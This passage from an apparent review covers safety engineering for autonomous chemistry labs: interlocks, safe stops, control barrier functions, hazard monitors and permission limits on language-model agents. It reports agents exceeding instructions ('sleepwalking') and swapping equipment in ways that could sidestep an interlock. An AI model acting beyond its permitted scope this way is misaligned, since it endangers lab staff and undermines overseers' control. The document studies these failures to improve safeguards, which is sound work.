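Better simulators can help find some problems earlier. *MATTERIX* (2026) describes a simulator that models liquids, powders, heat transfer and simple reaction rates as well as robot movements. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly tests and corrects a program in simulation before running it in a real laboratory. According to Setty and colleagues, PRISM's simulation covers the movement of plates between instruments but not the liquid inside a pipette tip.

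*Safe-SDL* goes further and proposes simulating each operation just before it runs, using a digital twin, a simulation that the laboratory updates to match its actual state. The software would first reserve the equipment so that no other program could change it during the check. It would then simulate the whole operation, because a mixture can exceed a limit before reaching a safe final temperature. Quick models would be enough for routine steps, but new materials and possible runaway reactions would need detailed ones. Even a detailed model predicts only the reactions that someone has included, so it would not have predicted the reaction between sodium and the solvent at T2 unless someone had already known about it.

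A program should go back to the first stage after any change, however small. In the Hein Lab's mock-up, changing one number by 0.02 led to a smashed vial.

### When stopping is dangerous

RABIT stops the experiment whenever a check fails, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can also be dangerous, for example if it leaves a robot arm holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into the arm.

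Stopping a program also may not stop the equipment. RABIT halts an experiment by triggering an error in the Python program. A hot plate already commanded to heat to 80 °C may continue heating after the program ends.

Cutting all power can be worse. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which reviews major accidents caused by runaway reactions, explains that a power failure can set off a runaway by stopping the cooling while unreacted material is still in the vessel. Loss of stirring can do the same by letting hot spots form. The bulletin recommends backup power so that a reaction can finish safely. HSE lists other emergency measures, including extra cooling and chemicals that slow or stop the reaction.

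A safe stop therefore needs a separate instruction for each piece of equipment. *OperAItor* (2026) gives an example from a simulated chemical plant. When the reactor reaches 348 K (about 75 °C), an interlock turns off the heating but turns on emergency cooling. If the reactor holds too little liquid, a different interlock turns off the heating and closes the outlet. For the invented reaction, a stop while the pump is adding reagent might work like this:

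| Equipment | Response |
|---|---|
| Pump | Stop |
| Heater | Switch off |
| Cooling | Run at full flow |
| Stirrer | Keep running; if it has already stopped, leave it off until a person has assessed the vessel |
| Robot arm | Put any vial in a free holder if the path is clear; otherwise stay still and warn people nearby |

The stirrer is the exception because restarting it could make pooled reagent react all at once. Full cooling also leaves unreacted reagent in the vessel, and the software has to account for it before anyone resumes the run.

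*Safe-SDL* proposes that a failed operation should end with a "rollback", the database term for undoing an incomplete change. A laboratory can close a door again, but it can't take reagent back out of a mixture. The program therefore needs a safe response for every point at which it might stop. It can turn everything off if the pump hasn't started, but once reagent is in the vessel, it has to keep the stirring and cooling running.

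The law offers little guidance on what a safe stop is. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) writes that anyone can stop an escalator with one button, but a process plant needs a shutdown sequence. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as one. For a self-driving laboratory, the people who know the chemistry have to define a safe state.

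The command checker must also allow the emergency response to run. If it blocks every command after an alert, it will block the command that turns on the cooling. The laboratory should give emergency commands their own short list of preconditions. It should test these commands with plain solvent in the vessel, triggering a stop before the feed starts, halfway through it and just after it ends.

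## Overriding the experiment while it runs

A command that passes every check can still become dangerous if the stirrer stops or the cooling fails after the reaction has started. Something then has to override the experiment software. An interlock acts when a measurement reaches a limit, while a control filter adjusts commands throughout the run to keep the measurement from reaching it. Detecting problems outside the vessel, such as a spill or an injured person, requires cameras and gas sensors.

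### Interlocks

An interlock has a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, such as a relay or a valve, that acts on the equipment. IEC (2022), which publishes the main international standard for such devices, gives an example of how exact the specification should be: a particular valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar.

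For a run of the invented reaction at 60 °C, the interlock could have its own temperature probe in the mixture and a small controller with no connection to the laboratory's computer. If the mixture reached 80 °C, the controller would cut the power to the heater and the reagent pump and open the cooling valve. The optimizer could not change the 80 °C limit, and the interlock would still work if the computer crashed.

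Cutting power is more dependable than starting emergency cooling. HSE's *Control systems* warns that active measures, such as emergency cooling, depend heavily on utilities. A valve that springs open when it loses power will still open in a blackout, but it won't help if the water pump has stopped too.

HSE calls this kind of device a trip and recommends that trips not reset themselves without a good reason. If the invented reaction's interlock reset itself at 79 °C, the heater and pump would start again with unreacted reagent still in the vessel.

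### How often a protection fails when needed

An interlock may sit idle for months, so its most important property is the chance that it fails on the day it has to act. Engineers group these chances into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the ranges:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
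| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

In an example from the IEC, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce this to about one death every 800 years.

An alarm that a person must act on is a much weaker safeguard. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, and at best 1 time in 100. According to Kenexis, a consultancy, the process industry's standard lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from ordinary control software. A laboratory should be at least as cautious about its own Python scripts.

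The chance of failure also depends on testing, because an idle interlock can develop a fault that nobody notices. Suppose such a fault occurs once in 20 years on average. With a yearly test, it goes unnoticed for about six months, so the interlock is not working 2.5% of the time, which is within SIL 1. A monthly test reduces this to 0.2%, which is within SIL 2. The test has to cover the whole chain, for example by warming the probe and confirming that the heater loses power.

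If two protections each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. If they instead share a temperature probe that causes half of each one's failures, the probe alone will disable both 1 time in 200, which is 50 times as often. IEC (2010) includes a method for adding such shared causes to the calculation.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to spot. Two interlocks with separate probes may still use the same power supply, or the same technician may calibrate both probes wrongly. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020), which uses a heat-producing reactor as its example, notes that a cyberattack could compromise both the control system and the safety system. An interlock with no network connection is much harder to attack this way.

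Many laboratories will never calculate an integrity level, but HSE still expects safety functions of low or undefined integrity to have competent staff, an unambiguous specification, and independence from the control system wherever reasonably practicable. A second probe and a relay would be a sensible start for the invented reaction.

### Control barrier functions

An interlock usually ruins the experiment it stops. A control barrier function lets the run continue but forces it to slow down as it approaches the limit. *Safe-SDL* proposes this method for self-driving laboratories. It models the equipment as

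ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state of the laboratory, such as its temperatures and the amounts of material, and ẋ is how fast that state changes. The term f(x) covers what happens without any command, such as the reaction giving off heat, and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. A safety function h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. In the simplest version, every command must satisfy

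dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin h can therefore shrink by no more than a fraction γ of itself per unit of time. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. When the experiment software requests a command u_AI, a filter replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition:

u* = the permitted u with the smallest ‖u − u_AI‖²

A request that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

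For the invented reaction, let h be 101 °C minus the mixture's temperature T. The condition becomes

dT/dt ≤ γ(101 − T)

Suppose the mixture is at 95 °C, nearly all the reagent has reacted, and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 6 K, so the mixture may heat at no more than 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 K per minute. If the software commands 2 K per minute, the filter cuts this to 0.6. At 98 °C the maximum would be 0.3. A mixture that always heated as fast as the filter allowed would be at 98.8 °C after ten minutes and would never reach 101 °C.

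If γ were 1 per minute, the filter would allow up to 6 K per minute at 95 °C, so the request for 2 K per minute would pass unchanged. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes higher values of such settings as less restrictive but more short-sighted.

The filter also needs accurate, prompt measurements. If the probe read 3 K low, the mixture could approach 104 °C, so the limit in the formula should be 98 °C. The simple condition assumes that the heater affects the mixture immediately. In the University of Chicago's sand-bath incident, hot sand kept heating the vials after the probe had reached its target. Some versions of the method handle commands that act through intermediate steps, but these versions need a model of those steps.

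### When no command is safe

Suppose a repeated pump command has left about 1 mol/L of unreacted reagent in the vessel at 95 °C. The reaction heats the mixture by 8 K per minute and full cooling offsets at most 5, so the temperature rises by at least 3 K per minute even with the heater off. The filter's condition allows a rise of at most 0.6 K per minute, so no available command satisfies it. The reaction also speeds up as the mixture warms, so the temperature will pass 101 °C in less than 90 seconds.

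The guarantee doesn't cover this case. *When are safety filters safe?* explains that a barrier function has to leave at least one permitted command in every state of the safe set. With this much reagent in the vessel, the formula 101 − T doesn't do that, so it isn't a barrier function.

The point of no return comes well before 95 °C. If the reaction's speed doubles with every 10 K and little reagent is used up on the way, the rates in K per minute are roughly:

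| Temperature | Heating by the reaction | Change with full cooling | Most the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 2.8 | −2.2 | 2.1 |
| 88 °C | 4.9 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| 95 °C | 8.0 | +3.0 | 0.6 |
| 101 °C | 12.1 | +7.1 | 0 |

Just above 88 °C, cooling can't stop the mixture from getting hotter, whatever the software does. Yet at 88 °C the filter would still let the heater raise the temperature by 1.3 K per minute, which would immediately take the mixture into that range.

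One remedy is to start with less reagent. If the heating rate is proportional to the amount of reagent, the cooling could hold the reaction at 101 °C as long as the vessel contained no more than about 0.41 mol/L.

Another is to make the filter act earlier by counting the heat that the unreacted reagent could still release. With c as the unreacted concentration, the safety function becomes

h = 101 − (T + 50c)

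The reaction itself doesn't change this margin, because using up 0.01 mol/L adds 0.5 K to T and subtracts 0.5 K from 50c. Only the heater and the pump can reduce the margin, so turning both off is always a safe command for the filter to give. At 60 °C with 0.60 mol/L unreacted, the margin is 11 K, and with γ at 0.1 the filter lets the heater and pump together reduce it by at most 1.1 K per minute. If the heater is off, the pump may add at most 0.022 mol/L per minute, so the filter would have kept the double dose out of the vessel.

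This version ignores decomposition and the change in volume, and it relies on an estimate of c. If that estimate is 0.1 mol/L too low, the calculated margin is 5 K too large.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds a barrier function from a set of states in which some permitted command can always keep the system inside the set. The resulting filter guarantees that the system stays within its constraints if disturbances are no larger than assumed. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation, which lacks this guarantee. The work concerns predictive control of linear systems, in which effects grow in proportion to their causes, unlike in a runaway reaction.

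*A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (Zhou and Matias, 2026) describes a feed controller for reactors that can run out of cooling. It adjusts the feed according to the cooling demand that the temperature controller computes. When that demand exceeds what the plant can supply, the feed controller reduces the feed, then restores it once capacity is available again. In simulations of an industrial reactor, including some with errors in the model, batches took about as long as with a much more complex predictive controller. Zhou and Matias did not test it on a real reactor. The approach would suit the invented reaction when the pump adds reagent slowly, but it can't help once all the reagent is in the vessel.

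The table also shows why the interlock should trip at 80 °C. An interlock set at 101 °C would be useless even if it worked perfectly, because the cooling would have stopped being able to control the temperature long before then. Even 85 °C would be too high if the cooling took a minute to start, since the mixture would be near 90 °C by then. Specification mistakes like these are common. IEC cites a study that traced 44% of 34 incidents involving control systems to the specification.

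### What *Safe-SDL* proves, assumes and has tested

*Safe-SDL* combines barrier functions with two other protections. The first is a set of operating limits, such as keeping a vessel below 80% of its rated burst pressure. The paper calls this set an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. The second is a transaction protocol called CRUTD, which includes the reservation and simulation steps from the previous section. The equipment runs only if the simulated result stays within the limits. The software stops the run if the real measurements differ significantly from the simulation, and it confirms the final state before releasing the equipment. The barrier functions run at a lower level, on dedicated hardware.

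The mathematical guarantee covers only the barrier functions, and it comes from earlier work in control theory. If the condition holds at every moment, the system stays in the safe set. *Safe-SDL* contains no proof that the protocol, or the combination of all three protections, keeps a laboratory safe. The temperature formula allows the temperature to rise towards the limit, but more and more slowly. *Safe-SDL* overstates this effect by describing the formula as moving the temperature away from the limit.

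The guarantee assumes that the model of the laboratory is right, that sensors report its state continuously, and that commands have enough influence over the dangerous quantities. The overloaded cooling system violates the last assumption. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that commands and measurements come at intervals, and relies on the protocol for safety in between. But a simulation completed before the run can't account for a stirrer that fails during it.

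*Safe-SDL* also claims that no single failure can cause harm without getting through several independent layers. That is doubtful if the layers share a model. Suppose someone enters the heat of the invented reaction as 30 K per mol/L instead of 50. If the simulation and a barrier function both used that figure, they would predict a peak of 96 °C for a mixture of 1.2 mol/L at 60 °C, but the true peak would be 120 °C.

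*Safe-SDL*, labeled version 1.0, reports no hardware tests of its own and leaves results from real deployments to later versions. It credits the catalyst near miss described earlier to a platform called UniLabOS, but gives no measurements. The benchmark results it cites show that language models often miss laboratory hazards, which supports the need for such a framework but doesn't show that this one works. Its rule for granting more autonomy is also weak. It suggests that hundreds of operations without an incident are typically enough, but 300 such operations would show only that the incident rate is probably below 1%.

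### Watching for people and fire

*Chemist Eye*, a monitoring system from the University of Liverpool, uses ordinary and depth-sensing cameras to detect people who are not wearing lab coats or who may have collapsed. Infrared cameras monitor places where a fire might start, such as a hot plate. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers questions about them, examines the pictures. If the system detects a missing lab coat, it freezes the mobile robots and plays a spoken warning. If it detects a collapse or a possible fire, it messages staff and uses the model to choose where to send the robots.

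The system scored 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions when the Liverpool team tested it on recordings from the team's own laboratory, replayed in a simulation. The team did not light fires or let robots move near people pretending to be hurt. The 88% is similar to the result of a test on 900 images of up to three people, some partly hidden from view. Two models that run on local computers were right 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

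The 95% comes from moving three simulated robots away from an accident or a fire. The result depended heavily on whether the model received a list of positions that other software had already judged safe. These are the successes in 20 trials:

| Model | Accident, no list | Accident, safe list | Fire, no list | Fire, safe list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 7 | 19 | 7 | 18 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
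| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 19 | Not tested | 19 |

Without the list, the models sent robots to positions that didn't exist, made them block one another, or parked them close to the danger. The simpler software that produced the list had already handled most of the safety task. A fixed rule that picked the nearest free position on the list might do as well as the models, but the team did not test one.

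*Chemist Eye* may also respond too slowly. The infrared camera reports a hot spot in about 0.3 seconds, but the local models often took 3 to 10 seconds to analyze an image, and longer when several people were in view. A solvent fire could spread before the robots had moved. The test threshold of 55 °C would also have to be raised for the invented reaction, which normally runs at 60 °C. The Liverpool team concludes that such models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" and sees more promise in using them to alert people. That seems right, and *Chemist Eye* should not replace a smoke detector or an interlock.

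### Watching for spills

*PREVENT* gives a mobile robot cameras and gas sensors to detect spills and dropped vials. While the robot drives, one camera watches the 70 cm of floor in front of it. A small neural network flags anything that differs from a clean floor, and the gas sensor flags solvent vapour above 2.5 parts per million. Either signal stops the robot. A second image model then classifies the hazard. If it's harmless, the robot continues; otherwise, it sends a picture to a chemist and waits for permission. Before picking up or putting down a rack, the robot similarly checks the spot it will reach into.

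Each detector made mistakes when used alone. The first network was right in 92% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and most of its errors involved small transparent objects or an uncapped vial at the back of a rack. The gas sensor was right in 88% to 90%, and its readings for isopropanol often stayed below the threshold even when there was a hazard. The threshold is the average reading from sealed vials of three solvents, so it isn't based on toxicity and could be far too high for a more poisonous chemical.

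The researchers used 54 runs to choose how to combine the detectors. Single detectors mainly missed hazards, and pairs tended to raise false alarms. They then ran the full system 60 times on a real robot, half of them with staged hazards, and it made no mistakes. Without the system, the robot failed in every run that had a hazard. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but 30 hazards without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, and the team had designed the system to find these kinds of hazards. The researchers say the image models need further training before the robot can take on other tasks.

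The checks added 8% to the time the robot took to drive between stations, and 15% and 57% to the times for two handling tasks. When the robot found a hazard, the runs took three to nine minutes on average, including the wait for a person. At night, the robot could wait until morning.

### False alarms

False alarms can lead a lab to abandon a protection altogether. The Berlinguette Lab gave up its safety sensors partly because of the risk of false alarms, but Wattoo and colleagues found that staff there still worried about people and expensive equipment and wanted additional safety measures. RABIT, the command checker from the previous section, could not replace the sensors because it doesn't account for people nearby. Wattoo and colleagues don't report the type of sensor or the number of false alarms, so it's impossible to judge whether better settings would have solved the problem.

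Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous runs but also flags 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 runs, it will raise about 50 false alarms and one real one. About 98% of the time, staff who respond to an alarm will find nothing wrong.

*Chemist Eye* would have this problem. In the 900-image test, its better model for spotting collapsed people caught 97% of them but flagged 17% of the people who were fine. At that rate, a camera that checked one person once a minute for eight hours would raise about 80 false alarms a day. Requiring three flagged images in a row before an alarm would help less than it seems, because someone kneeling at a low cupboard would probably look collapsed in all three.

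Combining two detectors means choosing between misses and false alarms. If each misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either detector objects | 1% | 19% |
| Stop only if both object | 19% | 1% |

*PREVENT* partly avoids this choice by letting either detector stop the robot, which does little harm, and calling a person only after a second check. That works for a robot on an empty floor, but a heating reaction may not allow time for a second check. In that case, it's better to use three temperature probes and trip the interlock when any two read too high. If each probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss, and the errors are independent, the interlock has about a 0.03% chance of each.

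Laboratories should also limit which events set off an alarm. HSE advises against alarms for anything that doesn't need an operator's attention, and recommends tracking how often nuisance alarms occur. The system can simply log a low solvent level, but a failed cooling pump needs an alarm, with a written response that staff have practised.

Staff will sometimes need to switch off a faulty sensor. HSE says that anyone who suppresses an alarm needs a way to make sure it becomes active again when it matters. In a self-driving laboratory, the software could block further heated runs until the sensor is working, so nobody forgets about it for a whole campaign.

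## Limiting what a language-model agent may do in the laboratory

The optimizers in earlier sections choose numbers. For the invented reaction, the software picks a starting temperature and a concentration, and one formula, T₀ + 50c ≤ 101, covers every choice it can make. A language-model agent can write the whole protocol, including the solvent, the vessel, the order of the steps and what to do if the yield is poor.

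Suppose the agent switches to a solvent that boils at 80 °C because a published paper reports higher yields in it. It keeps the temperature at 60 °C and the concentration at 0.60 mol/L. The formula still gives a peak of 90 °C, so a command checker that applies it accepts the recipe, although the new solvent would boil if the cooling failed. With the same 10 K margin, the limit would have to be 70 °C. If the new solvent had the same density and heat capacity as the old one, the highest safe concentration would be 0.20 mol/L.

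Safe exploration doesn't solve this problem, because SafeOpt needs a measure of distance between settings, and there is no natural way to measure the distance between two protocols, just as there is none for two solvents. There are more than 3.6 million ways to order even ten fixed steps.

Some agents already choose what to vary in an experiment. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents at AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, improved a method of making DNA without a list of settings to tune. The agents changed the washing solution, added a detergent, and raised the concentrations of cobalt chloride, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. Laboratories cannot set a range in advance for an ingredient they did not expect the agent to use, so they also have to limit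 what the agent is allowed to do.

### Who may do what in five designs

Five recent designs divide the work between agents, people and ordinary software in different ways:

- An agent at the University of Toronto orders measurements from a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and measures the masses of its molecules. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe its limits.
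- PUDA lets agents operate laboratory devices by typing short commands. Ren, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PUDA*, present it as a layer that can sit beneath any agent.
- La Agente Óptima sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization campaigns, as Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, explain.
- VERID is Google's digital twin for a liquid-handling robot, and the subject of *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*.
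- AutoDNA turns a request in ordinary language into a finished experiment.

| Design | What the agent may do | What people do | What the software refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-MS agent | Choose which samples to measure, order the runs and interpret them | Prepare the samples, approve the campaign's limits and switch the agent on | Runs outside the approved limits |
| PUDA | Combine device commands into protocols | Write and review the code behind each command; approve risky actions if the laboratory requires it | Unknown commands, missing inputs and values out of range |
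| La Agente Óptima | Write and run the campaign program, and propose experiments | On its flow-chemistry robot, certify the positions of the vials | Conditions that the robot can't currently provide, or a second campaign |
| VERID | Write blocks of commands | Vary by test, from diagnosing faults to nothing during the run | Blocks that fail in simulation |
| AutoDNA | Search the literature, design the experiment, write the code, run it and revise it | Supply reagents, clear waste and fix some failures | Code that fails in simulation, or reagents not in stock |

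In PUDA, engineers write a small program called a driver for each device, and the agent can use only the commands in that driver. An agent may help rewrite a driver between experiments but not during one, and the new version must be reviewed before use. This stops an agent from inventing a way to move a robot arm during a run.

PUDA checks each value against the range for its command, so it could accept a temperature and a concentration that are dangerous together. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not certify chemical safety, and they report no test of how many dangerous protocols it would stop. A laboratory could add the peak-temperature formula to a driver that controls both the heater and the pump.

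La Agente Óptima can control RoboChem-Flex, a flow-chemistry robot, over the internet. A program on the robot's own computer checks each request against the robot's current state and capabilities, and won't start any chemistry until a technician has logged in locally and certified where the vials are. Requiring a technician is sensible because a remote agent can't see that a vial is in the wrong place. The technician can still click "confirm" without looking, as users of other liquid-handling robots can.

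VERID keeps a running record of the liquid in every well and the position of every object. It runs the agent's commands on a copy of this record before sending them to the robot. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips. VERID also has rules against mixing incompatible chemicals, but the published tests used only food dye and water, so they did not test whether those rules block unsafe mixtures.

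### One request on its way to the instrument

The LC-MS agent provides the clearest record of where a request can fail. Its campaign looked for the best way to make an orange dye ingredient, an azo compound, from a simple starting material. A plate held 28 small samples, made with six oxidizing systems at four strengths, plus four controls. Suppose the agent wants to measure the sample in well E4. The request can fail at five points:

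1. **Approval of the campaign.** A researcher sees a card listing the goal, the wells, the measurement method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. If the researcher chooses "Deny", the plan remains a draft.
2. **The agent's server.** The software refuses if the emergency stop is on, the well is not on the approved list or is already waiting, or the injection budget is used up. It also refuses a method that differs from the approved one. A separate switch controls whether the agent may act by itself.
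3. **The laboratory's records.** The software checks that the user has access to the project and that the sample exists. It creates a measurement record before the job joins the queue.
4. **The instrument's computer.** A separate program refuses if another user has the instrument, the method is not on its own approved list, or 20 runs are already waiting.
5. **The start of the run.** The software checks the instrument's status immediately and reports an error if the run has not started.

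The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and these checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Three were identical requests that the agent kept repeating, and three were for wells already in the queue. Two came while another session was using the instrument, two were attempts to create a campaign that already existed, and one came when the queue was full. In the remaining call, the agent tried to run a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. The agent then posted the request in the project's shared chat and waited for a person.

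None of these requests was dangerous. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign didn't test whether the checks on those limits work. The campaign did show that ordinary software can catch the agent's clerical mistakes without a person watching. The longest gap between messages from the researcher was nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

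One change requested by a researcher bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new budget went directly into the campaign record without approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and extra measurements would have done little harm. But a temperature limit could be changed from 101 to 120 °C the same way, and every check that reads the limit from that record would then enforce the wrong value.

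A laboratory should therefore provide a proper way to change limits. If breaching a limit would be dangerous, the laboratory should also keep a copy of it where neither the agent nor the campaign software can edit it. The interlock's 80 °C setting is such a copy for the invented reaction.

The emergency stop also needs more work. Liu and colleagues never used it during the physical campaign. It blocks new requests but lets a run already on the instrument finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute measurement, but a heating reaction would need a full safe stop.

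The five checks also don't cover whether the chemistry is hazardous. The agent proposed a plate that included potassium permanganate and other strong oxidizers. This was safe because chemists reviewed the design, mixed the samples by hand, and used only about 0.2 mg of the starting material in each well. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the campaign. That could help, but it would rely on another language model's judgement, so the chemists should stay involved.

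### The dispute over AutoDNA

AutoDNA gives its agents the most freedom. One agent plans the experiment, and others search the literature, check the reagent stock, suggest improvements, write the code and run the instruments. In the workflow Wu and colleagues describe, nobody approves the plan before it runs.

*Nature* published a later version of the work in November 2026. In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA wrote digital information into 78 strands of DNA and read it back correctly. This took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, and people mainly cleared waste and restocked supplies, according to 网易科技's Chinese news report *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Turner (2026) adds in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, handled a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

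Turner quotes an exchange from *Nature*'s news coverage in which Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, objected that "you set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with points where a person must authorize the work and a way to watch and pause running experiments.

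The storage demonstration in the 2025 preprint carried little risk, because each strand was only eight DNA letters long, far too short to contain a gene. But Wu and colleagues present AutoDNA as a future service for non-specialists, who might make a dangerous request unknowingly or on purpose. Chen accepts in reply that the laboratory would need more protection than it has.

AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation first. In one case, the simulation caught an instruction to measure a sample that had not yet been loaded into the instrument. This is useful, but a simulation that checks liquid handling would also pass an experiment with a dangerous pathogen if the liquids were handled correctly. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou of Stanford University writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and recommends screening proposed experiments before they run.

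Having a person approve every operation would not be a practical answer to Lucks, because at AutoDNA's average pace that person would have to respond about once every 64 seconds for eight and a half days. It would be better to have a person authorize the plan, and to require another decision when it changes in a way that matters.

Some of those changes look minor but could remove a safeguard. When a heater was busy with another user's experiment, AutoDNA's agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler, a machine that heats small tubes. The substitution was harmless for the reaction they were running, but in the invented reaction it could move the mixture from a heater with a tested interlock to one that has no interlock.

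### Knowing the rules and following them

A natural way to judge an agent is to ask it safety questions. *Benchmarking large language models on safety risks in scientific laboratories*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), did this with LabSafety Bench, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 laboratory scenarios. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions, but none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios.

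Those models have since been replaced, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model knows. The difference between answering multiple-choice questions and working in a laboratory is more useful. An agent trying to raise a yield has to notice a hazard unprompted, whereas a multiple-choice question points out the hazard and lists the possible answers.

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested agents' actions more directly in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. They gave agents control of an atomic force microscope and set them practical tasks. The microscope feels a surface with a very fine tip, which careless movements can damage. Models that were good at answering questions about materials science could still operate the microscope poorly. Some agents also went beyond their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

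The models in that study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, and newer models may well follow instructions better. But the study is good evidence that a high score on a written test can't replace a test on the equipment. If an agent is allowed to move something that can break, the laboratory should test it with the same model, instructions and tools it will use in real work, and count how often it makes moves nobody asked for.

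AutoDNA provides a small example of uneven judgement. While writing code for a virus test, an agent added a step nobody had requested, closing the tubes before heating them to prevent evaporation. In the same program, it had left out a step that moved reagent into the wells, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty ones. The agent corrected the omission after checking the code against the descriptions of the instruments.

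Two newer agents have shown good scientific judgement. The LC-MS agent in Toronto flagged two samples as probable failed transfers, and three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the product. La Agente Óptima detected and corrected a measurement failure in the middle of one campaign, and in another it raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. However, neither system was tested on whether it would refuse a productive experiment because it was dangerous.

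An agent's behaviour can also depend on its limits. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns in which Claude Opus 5 chose which of 28 wells to measure, using data from the real plate. With limited budgets, it typically measured the best well on about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In a single campaign with a budget large enough for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection. That result may not be typical, but a laboratory that tests an agent under tight limits should test it again before loosening them.

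Agents may not learn from their own measurements. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues that randomly shuffled experimental results before showing them to an agent. The agent performed about as well as before, which suggests that it was choosing experiments based on what it had learned in training. Such an agent might ignore a heat measurement showing that the margin was smaller than expected.

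For this reason, the agent shouldn't decide which settings are safe. GoOSE could check an agent's proposals the same way it checks an optimizer's. This works for temperatures and concentrations, but a person would still need to check a new solvent.

### How small errors spread to later steps

An error in an agent's protocol can spoil more than one result, because later steps often build on earlier ones. In VERID's first test, for example, the agent had to dilute dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. The simulation accepted the protocol, but the real robot diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step.

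If each step diluted the dye 1.45-fold instead of twofold, 11 steps would dilute it about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold, leaving the last well about 34 times as concentrated as the software recorded. The agent detected that the readings were wrong and identified poor mixing as a possible cause. A person then watched a side-view video and found that some tips were pressing against the bottoms of the wells, where dense dye was collecting. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how it mixed the liquid, which brought the dilution to between 1.92-fold and 1.99-fold per step.

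With the invented reaction, even one such step could matter. Suppose the robot tries to dilute a 1.50 mol/L solution to 0.75 mol/L but dilutes it only 1.45 times. The concentration is then 1.03 mol/L, and a reaction at 60 °C would peak at about 112 °C. The plan, the formula and the software's record would all still show a peak of 97.5 °C. Measuring the concentration after the dilution would catch the error before the solution reached the vessel.

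A safety check can introduce an error of this kind. After VERID's simulation rejected the move with eight tips, the agent mixed the trough with seven and left the eighth dry. The seven wet tips carried about 41% extra dye into the wells, so the eighth looked faulty even though it was the only accurate one. The agent found the cause by designing a second experiment in which a different tip stayed dry. An agent that skipped this test might have wrongly adjusted the accurate tip.

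Some errors don't produce odd readings. Möller and colleagues describe a search for better catalysts in which a language model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection revealed. A team of experts, also limited to 160 experiments, found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model.

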